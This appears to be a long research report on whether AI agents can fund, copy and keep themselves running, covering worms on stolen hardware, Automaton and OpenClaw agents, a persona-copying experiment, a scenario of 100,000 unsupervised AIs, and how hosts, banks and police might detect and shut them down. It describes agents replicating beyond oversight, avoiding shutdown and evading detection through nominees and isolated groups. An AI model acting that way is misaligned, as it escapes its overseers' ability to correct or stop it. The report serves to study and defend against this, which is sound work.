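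The laboratory results can't supply realistic values for *a* or *L*. A better test would use a network where most machines are up to date, few have suitable processors and a security team can respond. The worm would have to find its own targets and run its model only on processors it had captured. Researchers could then vary the quality of the defences and see at what level the average copy stopped replacing itself. They should count machines that depend on another machine's processor separately, because those machines can't run the worm's model on their own.

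To test copying to rented machines, researchers would need to follow an agent beyond its first profitable month. The agent would have to pay an unconnected hosting company from its earnings, install a second copy of itself there and give that copy its own starting money. This would count as replication only if the second copy then covered its own costs. A test that stopped when the new server answered its first request would measure only installation, which models can already do in simplified tests.

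Researchers can lawfully test in real markets, with people watching, whether an AI system can copy itself to rented machines, but they can't lawfully or safely release a worm on the internet to see how long it lasts. The best evidence about stolen machines may therefore come from security teams that investigate real attacks. If they found a worm still running its own model on stolen processors months after its discovery, despite serious efforts to remove it, that would show an AI system can survive on stolen machines.

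## Agents that people release to support themselves

In 2026 several people openly gave agents a little money and told them to earn enough to keep running. This may be legal, unlike releasing a worm, and such an agent doesn't have to escape from anywhere. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI with cryptocurrency, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" both for agents that people deploy to keep running and for ordinary agents that break out and copy themselves.

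### Why someone would launch one

Qu and colleagues think that giving up control of an agent could make a developer more money, although the developer might hesitate to do it. They reason that many of the risks to an agent's income come from platforms that suspend its account or change their rules, and that an agent that could move elsewhere by itself would lose less. Other people might release an agent just to see what it does. Qu and colleagues compare these people to the creators of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web, which also began as experiments.

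The developer's motive affects where the money goes. If all the copies share one wallet with the developer, the developer profits but can also stop them by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the developer gets nothing. As a compromise, each copy can keep a private wallet and pay the developer part of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first.

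Those payments would slow growth. In the earlier example, each copy made $600 a month, of which $400 was needed to replace the 20% of copies that closed. If the developer took a third of the profit, the population would stop growing. Investigators could also trace the payments.

Partial examples already exist. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete. Most such agents rely on a single source of income, according to Qu and colleagues. This is typically the sale of "meme coins", cryptocurrencies whose value depends mainly on jokes and publicity.

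### How Automaton works

The clearest attempt to build a self-sustaining AI is Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software that the developer Sigil Wen announced on February 17, 2026. Its makers call it "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve".

When someone starts an automaton, the software creates a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to get an access key, so the agent needs no ordinary account. The person gives the agent a name and a "genesis prompt" containing its first instructions. The agent then works in a loop. At each turn, the model receives its identity, its balance and a history of its actions, decides what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. Its tools let it run programs, register web addresses and make payments. Between turns, a separate program checks the balance and carries out scheduled tasks.

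The agent buys what it needs from Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and sells access to models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. Under the payment protocol, x402, the seller's server replies to a request with a price, and the agent authorises the payment without a person's approval. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reported that Conway Cloud does not ask for a human account or an identity check.

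The agent cuts its spending as its balance falls. It uses the best models when it has plenty of money. When money is low, it switches to a cheaper model, checks in less often and drops nonessential tasks. When money is critically low, it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any way to earn, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

An automaton that does well can start a child by renting a new server, putting money in the child's wallet and writing its genesis prompt. Parent and child can message each other, but each has to pay its own bills. This copies the agent but not the model's weights.

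An automaton can also rewrite its own code and a file called SOUL.md, in which it describes itself. It is not supposed to change its three laws, which every child inherits:

1. Never harm anyone, including by fraud or by breaking into computers, even if the alternative is to stop existing.
2. Earn money only through honest work that others choose to pay for, without spam or scams.
3. Never deceive anyone about what it is or does, and let its creator inspect everything, but don't obey strangers.

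The third law would make ordinary banking difficult, because an automaton that followed it could not pose as a human account holder. But a model may misjudge what the laws forbid, as the Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' trial misjudged its invoices to strangers. The software is also open source, so anyone can make a version without the laws.

### What the makers claimed

Two days after the announcement, Wen said in an interview that thousands of automatons were running. He said he could tell because they kept checking the code-hosting site GitHub for updates, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). Wen was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, and the agents used them up within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

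These figures may show that many people installed the software, but they don't show that it made money. If Wen was paying for the servers, the agents weren't covering their own server costs. Wen mentioned prediction markets and online software as sources of income but was vague about which methods worked, saying that successful agents had reason to keep them secret. He expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well. Christopher wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale.

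Nobody appears to have published an audit of automatons or a count of how many have covered their costs. Such a count should be possible because each automaton is meant to register its identity on a public blockchain, where anyone can see payments to and from its wallet. An auditor would have to separate customers' payments from money sent by the creator or other automatons.

### What agents earn through x402

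Two studies of x402, the payment system that automatons use, show that there was little money to earn through it. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 11.64 million payments over 30 days on Base, the blockchain on which automatons register. The payments averaged about five cents and totaled $639,049. There were five sellers for every buyer, and the average seller received about $7.60. At the earlier estimate of $1,330 a month for inference, that would keep an agent running for about four hours. All the payments together would pay for about 480 agents' inference for a month.

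Much of this trade may not involve real customers. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026. They checked whether the money reached anyone outside the group of linked wallets that had sent it. In 21% of payments, it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round in a closed loop. Another 64% were payments within a group of linked wallets. Operators can create such payments almost for free, because the companies that process them cover the network's fees.

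Ling and colleagues could only narrow their estimate of genuine trade to between $187,861 and $20.3 million for the whole period, or about $20,000 to $2.2 million a month. The lower estimate counts only money that reached a publicly listed service from outside the service's own group, and would pay for the inference of about 15 agents. Of the 624 listed sellers that had received a payment, half had earned $3.96 or less in total.

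Automatons could have earned money in other ways, so these studies don't prove that none made a profit. But they make it unlikely that thousands of agents were supporting themselves by selling services to one another.

### First-hand reports

Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a 2026 funding application, describes a small test with different software. The applicant gave an agent a server, 21.50 USDC (a stablecoin worth about a dollar) and the job of paying for itself. A month later, its wallet held 22.61 USDC. The applicant paid about $10 a day for the server, so the agent's earnings of 1.11 USDC were less than half a percent of the month's bill.

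The agent seemed competent. It entered 50 competitions for paid tasks, had no entry rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from tasks that people had posted, and it never sold a product or service of its own. The applicant found a marketplace where 290 agents offered their services and nobody had ever hired one. The applicant asked for $8,000 to continue the research and acknowledged that one agent's failure might reflect that agent's limitations more than those of agents in general.

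A blog written in the voice of an AI agent, *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, reports a similar gap between spending and earnings. The agent had a budget of $30 a day for inference. One platform suspended its account, another rejected all its bids, and a third listed it but brought it no jobs. All five of its income sources failed within 40 days.

Both agents spent far more than they earned, as did the businesses in the Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs trials. The agents had weeks instead of days to find customers, which weakens the argument that those businesses lost money only because their trials were too short.

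### Buterin's objection and Wen's defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to Wen's project on February 19. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing." He used "feedback distance" to mean roughly how long an AI can act before people correct it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes his concern as the risk that a system with little oversight will pursue the wrong objective.

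Buterin expected the immediate result to be "slop" that solved nobody's problems. He thought the same approach would raise the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous. He wanted developers to choose the direction of AI progress instead of speeding it up.

In his interview, Wen defended the project as a safety measure. He argued that autonomous agents should develop in the open, where people can watch them. The software executive Nader Dabit also defended the project. In Christopher's summary, Dabit argued that progress in cryptocurrency has mostly come from people who built strange things before anyone else saw the point. Christopher wanted more such experiments, but in controlled settings.

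Wen's defence is partly right. Anyone can read the code, and public payment records reveal more about an automaton's finances than outsiders usually know about a small company. But reading the code doesn't reveal what each agent does with it, and Wen would not explain how the successful ones made money. Public code also makes it easier to run an altered version in secret.

The business trials support Buterin's short-term prediction, since Bottleneck Labs' agents sent thousands of emails that almost nobody wanted. His longer-term warning is harder to test. An agent that can't pay its bills won't go long without human correction, so the danger he describes depends on agents becoming much better at business.

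### Agents that consist of text files

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running agents on a person's own computer or server. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw received more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, within five months of its first release. Many people therefore already have the software they would need to launch a self-sustaining agent.

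A small set of text files distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists one file for operating instructions, one for the agent's personality, and one for long-term memories. OpenClaw gives the model these files at every turn. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that an agent can edit its own personality file and set up new OpenClaw agents. Many of these agents run where outsiders can't see them.

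*Personality Self-Replicators* estimates that an agent's files total about 50 kilobytes, which takes well under a second to upload. In its example, Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to the hosting company DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files and starts a second agent. Because the model runs elsewhere, such a copy could run on the free servers that some hosting companies offer.

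Copying such an agent is therefore trivial, but the copy still depends on a model provider. If that provider cuts it off and it has to switch to another model, it might behave differently.

### Moving a personality to another model

An April 2026 experiment tested whether a personality could persist after a change of model. The researchers chose a persona that people had shared on Reddit. Its instructions told the model that it was no longer made to serve and should become something of its own. They first trained a version of GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that it would readily adopt the persona.

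The researchers then let the persona plan its own copying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained to the persona how training worked and asked what a successor should preserve. Sonnet turned the answers into a list of topics and behaviours and used the list to write questions, which the persona answered. The researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o on the resulting 50 conversations, and later trained Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on them too.

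The models rated seven possible identities from −2 to +2 without seeing the persona's instructions. Each score was the persona's rating minus the average rating of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, and the copy scored +1.38, more than the original's +0.88. Llama's score rose much less, from +0.25 to +0.42.

In another test, the original model had to pick its own answers from pairs in which the other answer came from a copy, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the copies received the persona's instructions, the original picked correctly 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, so it could not reliably tell the copies from itself. Without the instructions, it distinguished the new GPT-4o from itself 98% of the time.

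The test may measure which answers sound most like the persona more than whether a copy is accurate. When the original had to tell its own answers from those of an untrained GPT-4o that had only the instructions, it picked its own just 22% of the time. It could evidently detect a difference, but it usually mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own.

Even so, the 22% result suggests that a page of instructions can produce a convincing copy without any training, at least on the same underlying model, which supports the idea that text files are enough to copy an agent's personality. The experiment didn't test whether a copy could do the same work, which would probably matter much more to a business switching to a new model than whether the personality stayed the same. The persona also earned no money, and the researchers provided the training tools, the helper model and the plan.

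### Would selection favour agents that spread?

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that once agents copy themselves in large numbers, evolution will begin to shape them. The argument has four steps:

1. Agents differ, because each one edits its files and collects its own memories.
2. A copy inherits its parent's files, including those changes.
3. Some changes help an agent earn money, avoid shutdown or start more copies.
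4. Agents with those changes become more common, even if nobody intended it and no agent wanted to survive.

The argument is sound if agents can make enough copies of themselves to replace those that shut down. Otherwise, selection only determines which line of agents dies out last. Selection on text files also can't give an agent abilities that its model lacks.

Selection might be slow too. In the earlier example, a copy that made $600 a month needed more than three months to save $2,000 for a new copy, so a line of agents would go through only three or four generations a year. Developers release better models more often than that, so most of the improvement in such agents would probably come from new models rather than selection.

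In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) simulated selection with simple programs instead of language models. Each program ran on its own server, shared freely licensed videos and held bitcoin. Every 12 hours, it followed fixed rules to decide whether to extend its lease, pay for a child or, if it was nearly out of money, send the rest to its richest neighbour. With €10,000 and no income, the population reached 33 servers and died out by day 153.

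In a second run, Dogariu and Pouwelse supplied far more income than the servers could realistically earn and suspended it whenever the population reached 60. The only inherited trait that could change was "caution", which determined how much money a server kept in reserve when it created a child server. While there was income, less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster. When income stopped, they also died slightly less often than the cautious ones, although the researchers had expected them to die sooner.

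Less cautious servers reproduced faster but did not take over the small population during the 510-day run. On day 450, the least cautious group made up 40% of the population and the most cautious group 43%. One likely reason is that the simulation pulled each child's caution part of the way back towards a standard value.

Agents might also spread by persuading other agents to adopt their ideas, which would cost much less than renting servers. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested this on a simulated social network for agents. The goal was a post that would make one agent change its files and write a new post that would do the same to a second agent. Long searches with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found no post that reached the second agent. The agents saw many other posts and were sceptical of what they read.

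If selection did take hold, it could favor agents without Automaton's three laws. If fraud paid better than honest work, those agents would have more money to create children. The standard software makes the laws impossible to edit to prevent this, but one person with an altered copy could start a line of agents without them.

### A scenario with 100,000 of them

The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario, imagines deliberate release on a large scale. It is a variant of *AI 2027*, a story about how AI might develop over the next few years. Someone publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with instructions and cryptocurrency. About 100,000 AIs are running without human oversight by November 2026, and about a million by April 2027.

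In November, 70% of these AIs exist to earn money, legally or otherwise. Most of them send some of it to the people or companies that launched them, and the others spend it all on more copies of themselves. Another 20% wage cyberwarfare for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are meant to be destructive. The moneymaking AIs are the most common because their owners give them a good start and because they concentrate on earning money, which pays for more copies.

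These percentages are the author's guesses. November 2026 passed without public evidence of anything close to 100,000 self-sustaining AIs, although hidden systems would be hard to count. The scenario was more accurate about technical ability, since Anthropic found in October that GLM-5.2 could complete simplified replication tests. Its weakest assumption so far is that agents can earn enough to multiply.

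### Does a person's help disqualify them?

The "minimal human instruction" condition in OpenAI's 2023 threshold allows a person to set the goal but not the plan, so an agent told only to support itself could meet it. Giving the agent starting money doesn't violate the condition either, because money is not an instruction. But the threshold also requires profit, and an agent that still depends on its starting money or later top-ups hasn't met that requirement. Automaton lets creators make these top-ups with a single command.

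| Case | What people provided | Minimal instruction? | Did it pay its own costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Money, a first prompt, and software with built-in ways to save money and make copies | Depends on the prompt | No public evidence |
| The agent that Manifund describes | A server, 21.50 USDC and a goal | Yes | No |
| BobClaw, the hypothetical OpenClaw agent | An account, an order to copy itself and the name of the host | No | No, Alice paid |
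| The servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse simulated | Fixed rules for every decision | No | Only with income that the researchers supplied |
| The persona experiment | Training tools, a helper model and a plan | No | It earned nothing |

Automaton is the hardest to judge because its makers wrote part of the plan into its software. They programmed it to switch to cheaper models when money runs low and gave it a procedure for starting a child agent. If the threshold applies to the whole agent, these features count as part of what is being judged. But OpenAI wrote about what a "model" can do, and a model that follows a ready-made copying procedure has shown less ability than one that works out how to copy itself.

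A general tool such as a browser or a wallet seems acceptable because the model still has to decide what to do. An automaton that made a lasting profit after being told only to support itself would therefore meet the survival half of the threshold. A fairer test of replication would be whether the model could rent a server and set up a child without the built-in copying procedure.

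## Who could find such a system and shut it down?

An agent that rents a server and starts a copy of itself relies on several companies, and any of them can stop it. The host can switch off its server, its model provider can reject its requests, and banks and payment firms can freeze its money. Company registries and the police can also act, but more slowly. Somebody has to notice the agent first, though, and *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent that harms nobody looks like any other rented server that sends requests to a language model.

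### The host of the server

A hosting company knows how a customer pays, how much computing power the server uses and where its traffic goes, but it doesn't normally read the customer's files. The company can switch the server off in minutes, and its terms of service usually let it do so without proving that the customer broke the law.

*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts look for servers that call model providers often, then check those for signs of danger. But many ordinary customers run agents too. Suppose a million of a host's customers run agents, and 100 of those agents have no person in charge. A test that caught 99 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 ordinary customers. The host would have to investigate about 100 customers for each self-sustaining agent it found. Complaints from victims would narrow the search, but an honest agent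 would cause few of them.

A line of agents can survive the shutdown of one server if another copy has the files and enough money to start a replacement. A host in a country that ignores foreign requests might never shut the agents down, and a network spread over many small hosts might have nobody who could. The forum post's example is Moltbunker, which its makers describe as a network where agents can run and copy themselves without a central gatekeeper. The post's author suspected it was a scam but thought a working version could plausibly appear within a year. Conway Cloud reportedly does no identity checks, but because it is one company, it could switch off every automaton on its servers at once.

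Hosting companies have the most power over a copy that runs a large model itself. Few of them rent out servers that can run Kimi K3, but almost any of them can supply the cheap server a copy needs if it buys inference elsewhere.

### Customer checks for compute

The US government came closest to requiring identity checks for cloud customers on January 29, 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the checks to know-your-customer rules in other industries and wanted them to keep foreign hackers off American servers. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the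 rule. Because it applied to foreign customers, an AI agent with an American company and an American nominee might have avoided most of its effect.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 does cover rented compute, but BIS (2026) issued it to close a gap in US export controls. Until then, the controls did not stop data centres from giving customers remote access to chips that nobody could ship to those customers without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

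Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A copy that rented one server with eight H100s would use about 1% of that.

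The rule gives data centres a reason to find out where a customer's parent company is, so they may check company customers more carefully. But they don't have to find out whether a human makes such a customer's decisions.

### The provider of the model

The provider of a rented model can see more than anyone else, because every request contains the agent's instructions and recent history. These may include its bank balance, its plans and messages from other copies. The provider can close the account and look for other accounts sending the same instructions.

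Some providers also check identities. In April 2025, OpenAI began to require government-issued identification from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit slows replication because one nominee could not open accounts for ten copies in a week.

Model providers have less power to shut down an agent that can switch to another provider. In early 2026, *Personality Self-Replicators* noted that only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, which left a few companies in a strong position, but it expected open models to catch up. If many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, a ban by one of them does little to stop the agent unless the others learn of it. A copy that runs the model on processors it rents has no model provider to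 ban it, although it pays far more for inference.

### Banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency

A bank can see who pays an agent's company and whom the company pays, and it can freeze the account. A card processor can hold back money or reverse payments. But neither necessarily knows what software the company runs. If a nominee has passed the identity check, the account may look like any other small online business's.

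US banks must identify the beneficial owners of their company customers, but the Treasury's financial-crimes agency, FinCEN, no longer requires them to do so again each time an existing customer opens another account. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal of November 17 to make that change permanent. The change would help an AI agent open several accounts for one company, but a copy of the agent with its own company would still go through a full check. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number, which would reduce the number of people who could act as nominee owners. FinCEN is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

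In 2025, Visa, Mastercard and Google each introduced a scheme for identifying AI agents that buy things. Broadly, a seller can check a digital signature to confirm that it is dealing with a registered agent, or that an identified customer authorised the purchase. A self-sustaining AI with a nominee's card might pass these checks. The schemes would be a greater obstacle if most sellers refused agents without a signature, because an agent would then need a cardholder even for small purchases.

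Holding cryptocurrency avoids the need for a bank, but the money can sometimes still be frozen or seized. The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze it. In March 2025 the FBI seized more than $15 million in the stablecoin USDT from North Korean hackers, according to the Justice Department. That was about 4% of the roughly $382 million the hackers had stolen in the four thefts involved. Automatons face the same risk because they pay their bills in stablecoins. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, though an exchange can refuse to convert it. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that agents might be able to issue new tokens faster than anyone could shut the old ones down, but they couldn't use those tokens to fund their servers unless someone was willing to buy them.

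### Company registries and the police

A company registry usually has only the names and addresses that the company files. US states can dissolve a company that stops filing reports or paying fees, but a company whose software meets the deadlines would avoid this. Dissolution also wouldn't shut down the server, and it would harm the system mainly if a bank or customer noticed.

With court orders, police can get and combine records from the host, the bank and the registry, search homes, and seize money. They need evidence of a crime first, so they may have no grounds to pursue an agent that does honest work and doesn't lie about its ownership. They also need help from other governments when the server or the nominee is abroad.

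### North Korea's remote workers

For several years, North Korean computer workers have used false identities, shell companies and American helpers to earn wages from US firms. Fortune (2025) reported that thousands of them do this, and that the United Nations estimates they bring in up to $600 million a year. Their scheme is the best available precedent for a hidden operator that sells work through people and companies that look legitimate.

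Most of the American helpers ran "laptop farms". Employers mailed laptops to a helper's home, and the helper connected them so that workers in China or elsewhere could use them remotely. Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona for workers who had stolen more than 70 Americans' identities, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme*.

Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey also supplied shell companies. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* names three LLCs that had no employees or operations, only bank or other financial accounts. US employers paid millions of dollars into those accounts, and the two men sent much of it abroad. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes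 how Erick Prince's company supplied employers with supposedly certified workers and Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm in Nashville. In Georgia, three men lent their identities to remote workers, and two of the men took drug tests in the workers' place.

| Helpers | Dates of the scheme | US firms | Workers' pay | Helpers' share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | 309 | $17.1 million | Not stated | 102 months in prison |
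| Wang, Wang and four others | About 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 108 and 92 months for the two Wangs |
| Prince | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Knoot | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Three men in Georgia | September 2019 to November 2022 | Not stated | About $1.28 million | About $59,000 | Pleaded guilty in November 2025 |

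Together, these schemes earned about $25 million over several years, about two weeks' income at the UN's highest estimate. Prosecutors have brought larger cases, but they often can't arrest the main suspects. In December 2024 they charged 14 North Koreans who allegedly worked for two front companies in China and Russia. The companies had at least 130 workers and made at least $88 million in about six years, according to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*. In the two years before the indictment, US authorities seized about $2.3 million from the group, less than 3% of the $88 million, and took down 29 of its web domains.

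### How the schemes came to light

Small mistakes exposed some of the workers. In June 2025, the security company Nisos received a polished application for a job as lead AI architect. Its hiring team noticed inconsistencies, and Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes how following them up led the company to a network of workers and a laptop farm. The websites of the invented firms in the 2024 indictment listed home addresses as offices and phone numbers with the wrong area codes. One contained an English version of the Latin placeholder text that web designers use.

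Employers sometimes missed such signs for years, and once investigators published them, the workers learned to avoid them. According to Fortune, some interviewers had begun to ask applicants why the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un was so fat, but an analyst told a conference that the question no longer worked.

Law enforcement has become much more active. The Record's *DOJ raids 29 'laptop farms'* describes searches in 16 states, announced in June 2025, and the seizure of 29 financial accounts. In September 2026, the FBI went to more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reported that researchers expected the disruption to be short-lived. The North Korean workers have already adapted. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that they now pay Americans to appear on camera and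 give fingerprints, and hire freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to do whole jobs for a fraction of the salary.

The five schemes in the table lasted about three years on average. If copies of an AI lasted that long, their closure rate would be about 3% a month, far below the 20% in the earlier example of a profitable population. But the comparison is loose, because a laptop farm held many jobs and could carry on after a worker lost one. The cases also include only people the police caught. Undiscovered schemes may last longer, and very short ones may never reach a court.

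### What carries over to an AI

The workers showed that shell companies and false identities can bring in wages for years, despite the US government's efforts to stop the scheme. They also did work that employers would pay for, which AI agents have not yet done at a profit without human help. An AI that sold reports online would not need a laptop farm or a stand-in for drug tests, but it would probably need a nominee to open a bank account.

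Where the Justice Department gave figures, the helpers received about 5% to 14% of what the workers earned. A nominee who charged near the top of that range could stop an AI from multiplying. In the earlier example of a profitable population, a 14% share of revenue would cut each copy's monthly profit from $600 to $390, just below the $400 needed to replace lost copies, so the population would shrink very slowly. At 5%, it would still grow. An AI's nominee might charge less than these helpers because lending a name to a lawful business is less risky than helping a government under sanctions. But the nominee might also charge more, because they could simply keep the AI's money.

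North Korea trained the workers and could replace any who failed. An AI without a government behind it has to pay for every replacement from its profits. A government could support an AI, but the AI would not be self-sustaining if it relied on that support.

Police can't arrest an AI, but they could go after its helpers, accounts and equipment, as US police did with the North Korean workers, whom they could rarely arrest either. An AI may be more vulnerable to this than a person, because a worker who loses every account can still apply for another job the next day, while an agent that loses its server and its model provider can do nothing unless another copy or a person restarts it.

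The Emotet botnet was taken down in 2021, but people rebuilt it, and it was spreading again within a year. A self-sustaining AI would need a surviving copy with some money to recover from a shutdown, but that copy could rebuild the system without human help. In either case, a month without activity would not prove that the shutdown had worked.

### Linking many companies to one system

An AI with 100 companies is safest if an investigator who finds one learns nothing about the others. Suppose copies of the AI work in groups of 10, each copy has a 2% chance of being discovered each month, and its records expose the rest of its group. A group then has an 18% chance of being shut down each month (1 − 0.98^10). For a group of 50, the chance is about 64%. Small groups would limit the damage, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion expected, but an agent that starts a new group has to get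 money to it.

Every copy needs starting money, and most of it would come from a parent system, so that payment may be the best clue. On a public blockchain, investigators could group linked wallets as Ling and colleagues did. Inside the banking system, each bank sees only its own part of the trail, and police may need orders in several countries to put the parts together.

Shared accounts can also connect companies. The Justice Department (2026) published 11 email addresses that it linked to the North Korean schemes and asked employers to check for them. Copies of an AI might similarly reuse suppliers or contacts, and a parent copy and its children may keep each other's messages. Investigators who seized one server could then identify several more.

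Shared software is weaker evidence of a connection, because OpenClaw is so popular that two companies that both use it may be unrelated. Unrelated companies may also use the same model and write in a similar style. Notes or instructions that a child inherited from its parent would be more distinctive, but usually only the model provider or someone with access to the server could read them. The resemblance would also fade as each copy edited its own files.

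Even a well-established link between companies wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since one person may lawfully own 100 of them. But a bank or web host could use the link to decide which accounts to review together, and could close them under its own terms. Banks and hosts that relied on similar style or software alone would also cut off many lawful customers.

### What would give a realistic closure rate

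Nobody has measured how quickly companies close the accounts of self-sustaining agents, and the business trials give only hints. Email services blocked some of Bottleneck Labs' agents within three days, but those agents were sending spam, and an honest agent might keep its accounts much longer.

A better test would follow a group of agents from the day they started, including those that never attracted attention. Their owners would stay legally responsible, and the testers would pay the bills of any agents that ran out of money so they could still measure how long the accounts lasted. The testers would then divide the number of closures by the total months the agents ran. If 50 agents ran for a combined 200 months and 30 of them closed, the rate would be 15% a month. To get the *d* in the growth formula, the testers would add the monthly rate of bankruptcy among agents without such support.

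They would need to record several other things:

- Which company acted first. If a host closed 3% of agents a month, a model provider 5% and a payment firm 8%, and they acted independently, the combined rate would be about 15%. An agent that did without a model provider would face about 11%.
- Whether the agent recovered. An account that reopens after two days is an interruption, but an agent that loses its only bank account may never trade again.
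- How many related agents closed at the same time, and what connected them.
- How the rate changed with the kind of work, the country of the host and the type of money.

A short test without any closures would prove little. If 20 agents ran for three months without a closure, the true closure rate could still be as high as about 5% a month. Hosts and payment firms could supply much larger samples from their records of suspended accounts, but they would first have to work out which accounts belonged to agents.

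The testers should also measure the rate when someone is trying to find the agents. They could have a team of investigators search for them with help from a host, a model provider and a bank, and compare the results with those for agents that nobody was looking for. The team would start with one known agent and try to find the rest, which would also show how much finding one copy endangers the others.
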